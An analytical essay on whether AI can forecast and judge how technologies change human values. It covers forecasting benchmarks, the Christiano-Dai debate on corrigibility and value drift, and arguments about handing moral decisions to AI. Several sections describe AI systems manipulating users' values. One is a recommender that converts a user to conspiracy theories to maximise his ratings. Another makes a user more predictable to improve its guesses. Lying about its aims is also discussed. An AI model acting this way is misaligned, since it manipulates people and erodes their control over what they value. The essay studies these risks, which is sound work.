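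Records of human forecasts do not establish how quickly forecasting skill declines over longer periods. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found few, partly because so many were too vague to score. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement is still better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

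New technologies make forecasting harder. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust for what is different now. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that this approach has repeatedly led both people and AI systems to underestimate AI progress. Forecasts of how AI will change people's values could be wrong for the same reason, since they depend partly on what AI will be able to do.

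Anyone deciding whether to adopt a technology also needs a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted in 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters and expected gradual improvement.

Even a correct forecast of what will happen if a technology arrives may not show what the technology causes. Suppose someone had asked an AI forecaster how many children Brazilian women would have if their area got the Globo television signal, and how many if it did not. Both answers could have been right, but the difference between them would still have overstated television's effect by a factor of ten, because Globo reached areas with smaller families first.

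AI systems might be able to correct for this by making a separate forecast for every combination of circumstances, such as whether an area is rich or poor and urban or rural. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. This can test causal reasoning, but it can't show how a real population's values would respond.

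Testing AI systems on real values has at least become cheap. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For the price of one human forecast, researchers could collect thousands of AI forecasts of how new technologies will change survey answers.

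## Whether more advanced AI would predict better

AI forecasters have improved quickly on questions that resolve within months, and later systems will probably be better. They could also improve forecasts of how values change where the problem is a lack of skill, but they may not be able to make up for missing evidence.

### More evidence and larger simulations

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) suggests that language models trained at scale for forecasting may have two advantages over people. They can combine huge amounts of material on thousands of topics, and they can update their forecasts quickly with new information. The ability to combine material matters more for predicting slow changes in values. Someone thinking of emigrating might know a dozen emigrants, whereas an AI system could compare thousands of accounts by people of similar age, family and beliefs,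 including people who considered leaving and stayed.

Advanced AI should help more with choices that many individuals have already made than with technologies that change a whole society. Each person who emigrates is a separate case to learn from. But the contraceptive pill was introduced in the Netherlands only once, and everything written about its effects there describes that one case. Reading more may help a system understand the case, but it doesn't supply another one.

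Simulated populations might partly make up for the shortage of cases. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models get better at imitating people as developers use more computing power to train them. One task was to reproduce how different groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey. Another was to predict individual Americans' answers in 2019 from their answers in surveys going back to 1986.

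The models reproduced current opinion steadily more accurately with scale. Opinion in Myanmar was among the hardest to reproduce, but Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error there could approach zero with as little as 83 times more computing power. This seems too optimistic, because it assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same amount of error. If each increase instead removes the same proportion of the remaining error, as in the general scaling law they describe, about a third of the error would remain.

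Models improved much more slowly at predicting later answers. The best model was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take over a thousand times more computing power, and that accuracy would never exceed 77% if the trend continued. A model could therefore become very good at describing what people think now without becoming nearly as good at predicting how their answers will change.

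The 77% figure isn't a limit on AI forecasting in general, because Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to reason or follow instructions. The models couldn't search for information, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Predicting one person's answer is also harder than predicting a national average, where individual quirks partly cancel out.

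Advanced AI could also compare options more consistently. The Pittsburgh project of the 1960s considered twenty technologies, which make 190 pairs. A human panel would get tired or change its assumptions long before it had compared every pair. An AI system could use the same assumptions throughout, which would help a government choose the technology least likely to weaken a particular value. However, those assumptions could be wrong. If the system overestimates how readily viewers imitate television characters, it will exaggerate the effects of television but not those of a new contraceptive, and may rank the two in the wrong order.

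Skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models on events that happened after their training data ended and found that accuracy varied greatly with the subject and the way researchers asked the question. Giving the models recent news improved their forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because they gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

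### Slow feedback

Feedback can improve AI forecasts when results arrive quickly. In *AlphaBet* (2026), researchers trained language models by scoring their forecasts against what later happened. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, improved from 41.6% to 50.5% accuracy on one set of questions and from 51.3% to 57.9% on another. The method scores forecasts made on several dates before the same event, so the model learns more from each result.

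Developers could train a system on twenty-year forecasts in the same way, by scoring the forecasts it would have made one, five and ten years before the result. But all these scores would depend on a single outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that when forecasts are scored on one outcome, a lucky forecast can score better than a well-judged one.

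It takes many outcomes to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a simple method correctly predicts whether support for a norm will rise or fall 60% of the time, and an AI system's true success rate is 70%. Researchers want a two-sided test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of independent forecasts they need is roughly

*n* = [1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180.

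The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. If the system were right 90% of the time, about 20 forecasts would be enough. Researchers could therefore tell fairly soon if a new system was much better than a simple method, but they would struggle to tell if it was only moderately better.

The requirement is much harder to meet because the forecasts must be independent. If a religious revival changes attitudes to sex, marriage and abortion together, a forecaster who misses it will get all three wrong. When every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, *N* forecasts provide about as much evidence as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 60 survey questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Adding questions hardly helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to only about five independent ones.

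At that rate, researchers would need about 38 separate sets of 60 questions to reach 180 independent forecasts. With one new set every twenty years in a single country, this would take over 750 years. Using many countries would be faster, but their results would also be related, because television and the internet reached many of them at around the same time.

Hardly anyone will still use a 2026 AI system by the time its twenty-year forecasts can also be tested, in 2046. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject. Tetlock and colleagues also assume that predictability declines faster for some things than for others. A good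 five-year record on values would therefore be encouraging, but researchers would still have to find out how quickly accuracy declines for values.

Personal choices again look more promising. If an AI system forecast how emigration would change the values of 1,000 people, researchers could check the forecasts five years later. The 1,000 outcomes would also be much more independent of one another than answers to 60 questions about one society. To estimate how much of the change emigration caused, the researchers would still need to follow similar people who stayed.

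### Christiano and Dai on value drift

Slow feedback also came up in April 2018, in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), where Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated how AI might change people's values. A *corrigible* AI is roughly one that helps its user and keeps the user in control. Armstrong imagines a billionaire who wants to give money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. An assistant could lead him to care mainly about animals or mainly about low administrative costs, and either would fit the values he started with.

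Christiano thought that a corrigible AI would not secretly try to change what he valued. He could ask what it was trying to achieve in a conversation and tell it to stop if it was trying to influence him in a way he didn't approve of. An AI could lie about its aims, but this would be a more blatant failure, and further questions might expose it.

Dai answered with a case in which the AI is honest but its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased. It openly offers to explain the arguments for and against a value, but it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument and explains them so clearly that they become very convincing. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers and still come to accept a mistaken value.

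Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted AI to change people's values only in ways they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He did not expect AI to eliminate moral error. Dai replied that small errors about how users want their values to change could "snowball into large amounts of value drift". He also pointed out that users may have little idea how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies might largely determine how they do.

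Small errors can build up if nothing corrects them. Suppose an AI system's mistakes shift its users' values by half a point each year on a 100-point scale. If the errors go in random directions, they will typically add up to about 5 points after a century, but if they all go the same way, they will reach 50. If people also undo a tenth of the accumulated error each year, even errors in the same direction will level off at about 5 points. Dai worried that nothing would undo them. Christiano's AI acts on what the user wants now, and a user who has come to accept a mistaken value will not ask for help getting rid of it.

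Christiano then asked whether drift caused by AI would be worse than drift caused by other technologies. Dai expected that once superintelligent AI existed, most or all communication between people would pass through it, so it would have a much greater effect than any other change in communications. Christiano agreed that AI would have a larger effect than past changes. But he thought it plausible that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religiosity had caused more value change without people's endorsement than AI would. An aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its users want, would at least be trying to limit the disruption, even if imperfectly, whereas nobody designed factory work to limit it.

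He also saw no principled reason to think that the changes of the last few centuries were good but those caused by AI would be bad. He expected both to be good on average, but he thought that people who let their values drift give up the option they still have to change them in the ways they would most endorse.

Christiano's historical comparison is hard to test because nobody has measured how much of the change caused by schooling or secularisation was unendorsed. Measuring this would require knowing what people in 1800 would have thought of modern values after informed reflection. His argument also depends on AI being good at prediction. An AI system can avoid unwanted changes in values only if it can foresee them, and good intentions would not help it foresee that a new way of working will weaken family ties in thirty years.

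Christiano worried that AI might have a greater advantage over humans at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it, and he saw moral and philosophical competence as part of this problem. The same worry applies to forecasting values. A developer can find out within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but may have to wait decades to learn how such conversations affected a society. AI could therefore become good at changing values well before it becomes good at predicting the long-term results.

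Christiano also suggested that an AI could be cautious about irreversible decisions while people worked out what they valued. Dai doubted this would be enough if other fields advanced very quickly, since new technologies could force people to decide before their moral understanding caught up. He wanted AI to be at least as competent at moral philosophy as at science, technology and persuasion. They eventually agreed that these problems existed and that corrigibility alone would not solve them, but Christiano gave them a lower priority.

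### Forecasters that change people's values

An economist's forecast may influence people who hear about it. An AI system can also influence them through its other work, such as choosing what they read, advising them and helping to invent the technologies whose effects it is predicting. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. In the study, 240 people chatted with an AI model and then guessed its moral opinions. One group used a model trained only on text from before 1930, and the other used a present-day model. People in the first group became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. This was a change in beliefs about history rather than in values, but it came from one short encounter.

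Ammann's essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes how an AI system can improve its predictions by changing the person it serves. A personal assistant has to guess what its user wants, and it will make fewer mistakes if the user's tastes become simpler. Suppose a woman orders a burger and fries 60% of the time, so an assistant that always predicts this meal is right 60% of the time. If its suggestions lead her to order it 90% of the time, the assistant will be right 90% of the time without understanding her any better. Her choices can narrow in this way without anyone intending it.

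In a comment on the essay, a researcher who has worked on recommender systems disputed that AI would generally make people more predictable. A system might do better by making someone's tastes more erratic, if they would then like nearly anything it offered. Many recommender systems also optimize only for the next click, so they don't plan how to change anyone in the long run. Clickbait may get that click and make the user less predictable later. Ammann accepted that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from companies' profit motives. The researcher was more worried about systems that pursue a goal over many steps, because they can learn to change people's values to reach it.

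*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen using an imaginary man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates such content −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

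A system that can predict how Bob will change can more easily exploit that change. Better forecasting could therefore increase unwanted value change if that serves the system's goal.

Judging everything by Bob's original values doesn't solve the problem. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he began to lose interest. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry about whole societies. If many people use assistants tied to older values, the assistants may slow changes in the society's values. Those values would then be easier to predict, but only because AI was holding them in place.

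Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for AI systems and find that all of them either risk encouraging unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. One of these goals judges a system by the values a person would have developed without it. This doesn't tie Bob to his initial values, but it prevents the system from helping him improve on the values he would have developed anyway. It also requires a conditional forecast of his values without the AI, which is the hardest kind of prediction to check.

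That forecast becomes even harder once AI is part of nearly everything people do. AI systems would try to provide what people want while also influencing what they come to want, and each change would affect the next. To predict where this leads, an AI forecaster would have to predict what other AI systems, some more capable than itself, would invent and argue.

In some feedback systems, small errors grow until a detailed forecast is useless. If an error in forecasting a value doubled every five years, a 1-point error would become 16 points after twenty years. Measuring people's values ten times as precisely would delay that by about 17 years, and another tenfold improvement would add another 17. Nobody knows whether values in a society full of AI would behave this way. They might settle down, or vary within limits that are easier to predict than the exact path. But if errors do grow this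 way, even enormous improvements in AI would only modestly extend how far ahead forecasts are useful.

### What could be checked first

Researchers could test whether an AI system's forecasts are consistent without waiting decades for the outcomes. For example, its overall forecast of support for a norm should equal the average of its forecasts if a technology spreads and if it doesn't, weighted by the probability it assigns to each case. They could also check whether its forecasts change when they reword the question or reorder the options. A system that failed such tests would be a poor basis for choosing between technologies, though passing them would not show that its forecasts were accurate.

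Models trained only on old text would allow fairer tests on past changes, under certain conditions. Yakura and colleagues point out that the cutoff date must hold for the whole system people use, including any later training, not just the base model. They also note that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cutoff, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of hindsight. Underwood and colleagues warn that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour, so the choice of text also matters. A model could learn the opinions of people who published in 1930 and still be wrong about everyone else.

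Researchers could also check forecasts about new technologies against gradual rollouts. Each rollout would be roughly one case, however many survey questions it included, so the sample-size calculation should count rollouts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends replacing the language model while keeping the search tools and other software the same, which would show how much the model contributes.

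A company could test whether a system predicts people's values or steers them by offering an assistant to a random half of a group of volunteers and forecasting what everyone's values will be a year later. If the forecasts were much more accurate for the people who used the assistant, the assistant might be making them more predictable, but the system would also have more information about them. Researchers could remove that difference by giving the forecasting system the same information about both groups. They should also measure the size and direction of any changes, since an assistant can alter people's values without making them more predictable.

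*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should measure and govern AI's influence on what people come to want, instead of treating those wants as fixed. A trial like this would be one way to measure that influence, but only while some people still don't use AI. Even they might change because their friends, employers and newspapers use it, and the comparison would then miss part of the effect. Randomising whole towns or schools would reduce this problem, but each would count as roughly one case, so the trial would need many towns or schools. The size of the influence is still unclear. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, existing tests have not yet established that AI forecasts change the outcomes they predict.

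## Arguments over whether judging a known change is easier

Researchers could measure how much an AI assistant changed people's values by giving it to a random half of a trial's volunteers, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change was good. That may seem easier than measuring the change, because if we knew exactly what a technology or choice would do to our values, we could say whether we wanted the result.

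### The claim

Suppose a forecaster has told a legislature what values people will hold if it licenses a technology. The claim is that predicting those values was harder than judging, by some standard, whether a world with them is better than one without them.

"Easier" could mean that the decision takes less effort, that people make fewer mistakes, or that they agree more. Effort matters least, since people can judge a future society quickly and still be wrong. Mistakes matter most but are hard to count. A survey can show that a forecast of 45% support for a norm was 10 points too low, but not whether 45% support would be good. Agreement is easier to measure, but people may agree because they share a prejudice.

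The claim also depends on what the legislature knows. The legislature can't learn how people will live, or whether they will be lonely, from a forecast that support for marriage will fall by 10 points. The claim is most plausible if the legislature knows both the future values and all the important consequences, though even then it would know them only from a description.

### The case for it

Many disputes that seem to be about values are partly about facts. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators oppose a new contraceptive, 35 of them only because they expect it to leave more children without fathers. If a reliable forecast shows that it won't, opposition falls to 25 without anyone changing their values.

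This works less well when the fact is a change in values. All 100 legislators might accept that the drug will make people more relaxed about sex outside marriage. That might be why the remaining 25 oppose the drug and why others support it.

A second argument is that recognising a bad outcome is easier than foreseeing it. To predict that contraception could lead to more births outside marriage, a forecaster had to work out how far a taboo would weaken and how many couples would respond. Someone who could never have made that prediction can still say whether they mind the result. Similarly, checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, even though solving it can take an hour. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that readers can likewise see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good without being able to match it.

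But checking a sudoku is easy only because the rules define a correct solution. Wei Dai has worried that AI will speed up progress mainly on problems whose answers are relatively easy to check, and that philosophical problems may not be among them. Nobody knows how to state many philosophical problems precisely enough to say what would count as solving them. The second argument is therefore strongest for extreme outcomes. Nearly everyone could recognise that a society that tortures children is bad, but ranking two decent societies is much harder if one values privacy more and the other openness.

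The last argument is that we could put off the judgement or leave it to people with plenty of time, good information and no reason to be afraid. In Dai's version, the judges are detailed computer simulations of human brains, living together in a safe, familiar virtual world where nobody can manipulate them. Running such a simulation would take far too much computing power at first, so an AI system could instead aim for what these idealised people would approve of, using what real people say as evidence. This resembles the test of whether people would endorse a change after informed reflection.

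### Experiences that people have to live through

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people cannot assess some outcomes from a description. She distinguishes *epistemically transformative* experiences, which people have to live through to understand, from *personally transformative* ones, which change what they care about most, though an experience such as having a first child can be both.

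Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say they love it but that no human could understand why. Their reports don't settle whether you should do it too, because becoming a vampire may be what made them like it. The usual method for making a rational choice is to give each outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. Paul objects that you can't give a value to a life if you can't imagine what living it would be like. People also tend to underestimate how much they will change, but this problem would remain even if they predicted the change perfectly.

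Paul doesn't think every new experience raises this problem. People can know they should avoid being eaten by a shark without having experienced it. For the difficult cases, she suggests that people choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may be a reasonable way to decide whether to become a parent, but curiosity about the result would hardly justify a legislature in changing the values of millions of people.

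In a discussion with Dai, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens. Hitchens had said that waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, was an acceptable way to interrogate people. He then agreed to be waterboarded and quickly changed his mind. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, since interrogators would have no use for it otherwise, but he evidently learned something that no description had taught him. Shah concluded that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people who reason about it from a safe distance.

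Dai replied that the idealised judges could also choose to be waterboarded, once they had worked out how to do it safely. Unlike real people, they would never have to face a strange experience before they were ready. Shah then withdrew his claim that real people would be more trustworthy. He also worried that a judge living in comfort might refuse to be waterboarded even if someone else's fate depended on what the judge would learn, and this worry is harder to resolve.

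Dai's reply works well for Hitchens, who probably hated cruelty before and after he was waterboarded and had only misjudged how cruel it was. It works less well for experiences that change a person's values. Suppose twenty judges want to assess parenthood, and ten of them have children so that they can report back. Those ten may now care more about security and less about adventure. If the two groups disagree, the parents know something the others don't, but parenthood has also changed their standards. More experience would not show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

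### Situations unlike any we know

Dai draws another reason to doubt human judgement from machine learning. An image classifier can be very accurate on photographs like those it learned from, yet make absurd mistakes on unfamiliar ones or ones altered to fool it. People also formed their values in a narrow range of situations, and Dai thinks that outside it those values may no longer apply, or may give "essentially random answers".

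He gives the example of a computer game in which a species of seemingly sentient creatures has evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, and does it still help if the player never intends to resume it? If two identical copies are running on one machine, may the player delete one? Leaving everything running could also be wrong, because it could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere. The player doesn't need a forecast to answer these questions, but could know everything about the game's code and still not know what to do.

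If people's judgements about such cases were no better than tossing a coin, even a perfect forecast would lead to the right choice only half the time. But Shah thinks the comparison with image classifiers is weaker than it looks. Quick intuitions may fail in new situations, but people can also reason explicitly, and they often know when they aren't equipped to judge. People have used explicit reasoning to cope with environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers can fail on images very similar to their training images.

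Another participant thought intuition was safer than reasoning. A grand theory might imply that a golden age requires killing a whole class of people, and a gut feeling that this is wrong would be a good reason to stop. Dai came to see intuition and reasoning as checks on each other. These checks fail when both are wrong in the same direction, which can happen when people reason towards a conclusion they already want.

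New technologies may also be harder to judge than situations that arise by chance, because companies develop the ones that people seem to like. Dai points out that an AI system trying to learn what we most want could in effect be searching for cases where our values lead us to the wrong judgment. Suppose it rates a thousand possible futures by how good they look to us. Some will look better than they are and others worse, and the top-rated one probably ranks first partly because we overrate it. An outcome that everyone finds irresistible would therefore deserve more checking than one that merely seems good.

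### Whose values should count

Paul and Dai discuss how well people can apply a standard. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about whether the standard should be a person's present values or their later ones, a question that would remain even if people could apply either standard perfectly.

Suppose somebody knows every effect of a choice. Staying the same scores 7 out of 10. Changing scores 5 by their present values and 10 by the values that would result. Pettigrew's approach is to combine the scores of a person's different selves in a weighted average, much as a group might combine the preferences of its members. If *w* is the weight on present values, changing is better when

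5*w* + 10(1 − *w*) > 7,

which is true only if *w* is below 0.6.

| Weight on present values | Staying the same | Changing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | Staying |
| 0.8 | 7 | 6 | Staying |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | Changing |
| 0 | 7 | 10 | Changing |

The person already knows all the effects, so what they still need is a reason for choosing one weight rather than another.

Giving present values all the weight would let a 20-year-old commit their 50-year-old self to a career the older self will hate, as long as the 20-year-old admires it enough. It still has some appeal, since those are the values the person is acting on. Giving resulting values all the weight is worse. A drug that made people delighted to spend their lives counting blades of grass might score 10 by the values it produced, and everyone would have a reason to take it. Most people would want a weight somewhere in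 between, but it could be above or below 0.6.

The result also depends on how the scores are combined. The example assumes that a person who doesn't change will keep scoring their life at 7. We could instead judge both lives by both sets of values. If the changed person would score the old life at only 3, then the unchanged life scores 7*w* + 3(1 − *w*), and changing is better whenever *w* is below about 0.78. Someone whose *w* is 0.7 would reject the change by the first method and accept it by the second.

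The scores may not be comparable either. If the changed person is simply more enthusiastic about everything, their 10 might equal only an 8 on the scale they used before the change. Under the first method, changing would then be better only if *w* were below a third.

In a society, some of the people who will hold the resulting values have not been born yet. Suppose a technology's effects last 100 years, the population stays the same size and every year of life counts equally. If people alive today will live through 40 of those years on average, we might give their present values a weight of 0.4, and the change should go ahead. If the effects last 50 years and people alive today will live through 35 of them on average, the weight is 0.7, and a legislature should refuse the change. This weighting is rough, because the technology will also change the values of people alive today, and some people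 think those who don't yet exist should have no say.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

The score of 10 in the example may not be as good as it looks. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this an *adaptive preference*, a preference people form unknowingly because it fits what they can get. He contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended.

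If people adapt like this to whatever happens, their approval of a change is weak evidence that it was good. Suppose a population would come to rate its life at 8 with or without a technology. Both ratings would be sincere, but we couldn't use them to tell which world is better. A high rating after a change is evidence in its favour only if people would have rated some of the alternatives low.

Present values may be adaptive preferences too. A woman who wanted no career in 1950 might have wanted one if she'd had access to the pill and to law school. Judging the pill by her 1950 values would then give weight to a preference that her lack of choices had helped create. Adaptive preferences are therefore a reason to doubt both earlier and later values, and don't by themselves favour either.

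Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from ones that people acquire by learning. If somebody lowered the branch, the fox would probably want the grapes again. A person who has tried both the city and the country and prefers the country will usually still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. If people who grew up with constant surveillance say they don't care about privacy, a researcher could test whether this is an adaptive preference by offering some of them a cheap and easy way to have privacy. If most of them took it up and kept it, their indifference was probably an adaptation. Researchers can't run this test if nobody can still offer the alternative, which is often the case after a large social change.

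### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson also distrusts the approval of people who come after a change. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes in values usually end a fight between factions. He asks how far we can trust the winners, who celebrate and have stories about why everyone should be pleased with the result.

He thinks many modern changes in values have been harmful. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures. This selection needs many different cultures and strong pressures on them, and it needs more of both when their surroundings and norms change faster. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. War, famine and disease tested them often, and neighbours soon replaced any that adopted harmful norms.

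Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, in Hanson's view, into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Technology and business practices still improve, because one firm can try something new and others can copy it. But one family can't easily try a new marriage norm by itself. Hanson therefore expects such norms to drift in harmful directions, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign. He thinks population and innovation will decline if current trends continue. Religious groups such as the Amish would then come to dominate. The Amish double in number about every twenty years, a rate that multiplies a group by about 33,000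 in three centuries.

The essay *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift would be bad. It argues that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should, and that Hanson regrets losing things his own culture values, such as liberal norms and rapid innovation. In a reply below the essay, Hanson accepts that the point is to save things we value, and says he uses the outside view to make people see the threat. He says Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it.

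This reply makes survival a condition for keeping whatever we value now, rather than a neutral standard for judging values. Hanson similarly argues, to people who say they don't mind being maladaptive, that a lineage that dies out can't achieve its other goals either. That is true, but a culture could survive by giving up everything its members cared about. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which is sympathetic to Hanson, finds something circular here, because we want to protect parts of our culture from natural selection, but on Hanson's account that wish is helping to destroy the culture.

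Using Hanson's test also requires a forecast. Differences in birth rates take centuries to determine which cultures survive, so anyone who applies the test today has to predict what will happen to population and innovation over that time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* expresses doubt that anyone can. It cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two scholars of cultural evolution, who think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population. By Hanson's standard, someone who knew exactly how a technology would change people's values might still have to make a harder prediction to judge whether the change was good.

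### The reversal test

Hanson thinks we should fear changes in values unless somebody has checked them carefully. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, presents a test for detecting when this sort of caution is only a preference for the way things are. Its main example is raising human intelligence. Anyone who thinks raising it would be bad should be asked whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is the best. If they can't, they may have a bias towards the status quo.

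The test applies fairly easily to a value. Suppose someone objects to a technology because it would make people care less about privacy. Would they want people to care more about privacy than they do now? If not, they are implying that the current level of concern is the best one possible. There may be a good explanation, such as that the law and people's habits suit the current level, or that any change would be painful. Bostrom and Ord allow for explanations of this kind.

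They give a second version for people who think they have such an explanation. Suppose a fashion for sharing everything online is about to reduce concern for privacy, and a school programme could keep it at its present level. Years later the fashion passes, and concern will rise above that level unless the schools end the programme. Someone who would have started the programme but would not end it seems to accept that more concern for privacy is better. That gives them a reason to want more of it today, even without the fashion.

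The test is less decisive for values than for intelligence. A person can judge a rise in intelligence by its effects on health or happiness, which are separate from intelligence. When the change is in values, those values may also be the standard for judging it. Somebody who judges by present values will tend to find a move in either direction worse, just as a person who likes tea with one sugar dislikes it with none or with two. That isn't a bias, but the objection does rest on giving present values nearly all the weight. People who come after the change could fail the test for the same reason, since they may reject both a return to the old values and any further change.

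### Judging how the change came about

Ammann proposes to ask how people's values changed, as well as what they changed to. A change is *legitimate* if it comes about in the right way, and she treats people's ability to explore and revise their own values as central to this. She thinks AI developers can fail by building systems that cause illegitimate changes or systems that prevent legitimate ones. The second failure might happen if a system turned people's values into very explicit targets. People with a precise number to aim at may stop asking whether it captures what they care about, a problem Ammann calls value collapse.

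This has a practical advantage over waiting for the outcome. Someone can object to a company that hides information from its users, or makes it hard for them to leave, without predicting what those users will end up valuing or choosing between their earlier and later values.

But a process can be better or worse than its result. In Dai's case of the honest AI adviser, a good process has a bad result. The American stigma against children born outside marriage gradually faded, which was a good result of a poor process.

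It can also be hard to tell a good process from a bad one. Dai notes that manipulation is easy to optimise for, because the manipulator only has to check whether the target has accepted the value. Defending against it is much harder, because nobody has a clear rule for separating manipulation from useful discussion. A person could avoid all manipulation by cutting off contact with others, but that would also stop their moral development. Ammann herself says more work is needed to establish when a change is legitimate.

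Judging a process also requires knowing what caused the change, and researchers often still disagree about that long afterwards. For *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson collected 16 possible causes of the modern era's rapid changes, then asked poll respondents and six language models which mattered most. He would have preferred to poll historians but couldn't afford to.

### Leaving the judgement to AI

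In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes moral decisions, once they are aligned, coherent, well tested and good at philosophy. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes without noticing, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid this. He doesn't think asking AIs for advice would be enough, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. If an AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was extremely important, most would probably carry on as before.

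He envisions systems that would look for moral truths and follow any they found. If there are none, the systems would look for a compromise. For example, if 50% of people would accept one moral theory after reflection, 30% a second and 20% a third, the AI would decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would. This is another way to set Pettigrew's weights, and it requires forecasting what everyone would think after reflecting.

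One objection is that the AI's conclusions might be alien to us, and humans could end up with a future they would hate because of arguments they can't follow. Some existing philosophical arguments could have this effect. For example, Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the argument that evolution gave humans moral beliefs that helped them reproduce, so we have little reason to think those beliefs are true. They warn that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values, and that an AI system might act on them.

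Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change dramatically anyway given enough time, unless somebody locks in the present ones, which he thinks would be frightening. That is a good argument against locking them in, but it doesn't show that every large change is equally acceptable. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide how to use more distant resources.

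Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if you would care about something after ideal reflection, you have a reason to care about it now. He compares this to being about to drink something that you don't know is poisoned. You would refuse it if you knew, so you have a reason to refuse it now. But learning about the poison changes a belief and leaves the wish to stay alive as it was, while moral reflection might change what a person wants. Whether they should accept that change depends on whether their present or their later values ought to govern the choice. His reply is convincing if there are moral truths that reflection reveals, but otherwise we still have to choose how much weight to give each set of values.

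People would also need to know that the AI reflects well. Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60%" odds that humans could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of his plans relies on good reasoning being easier to recognize than to produce. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until some were better than the philosophers, those systems would grade the next ones, and so on. On a podcast from the research group Forethought, interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that this sort of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Small errors could add up. If the graders had a 90% chance of choosing the better reasoner at each of ten stages, they would have only about a 35% chance of making no mistakes.

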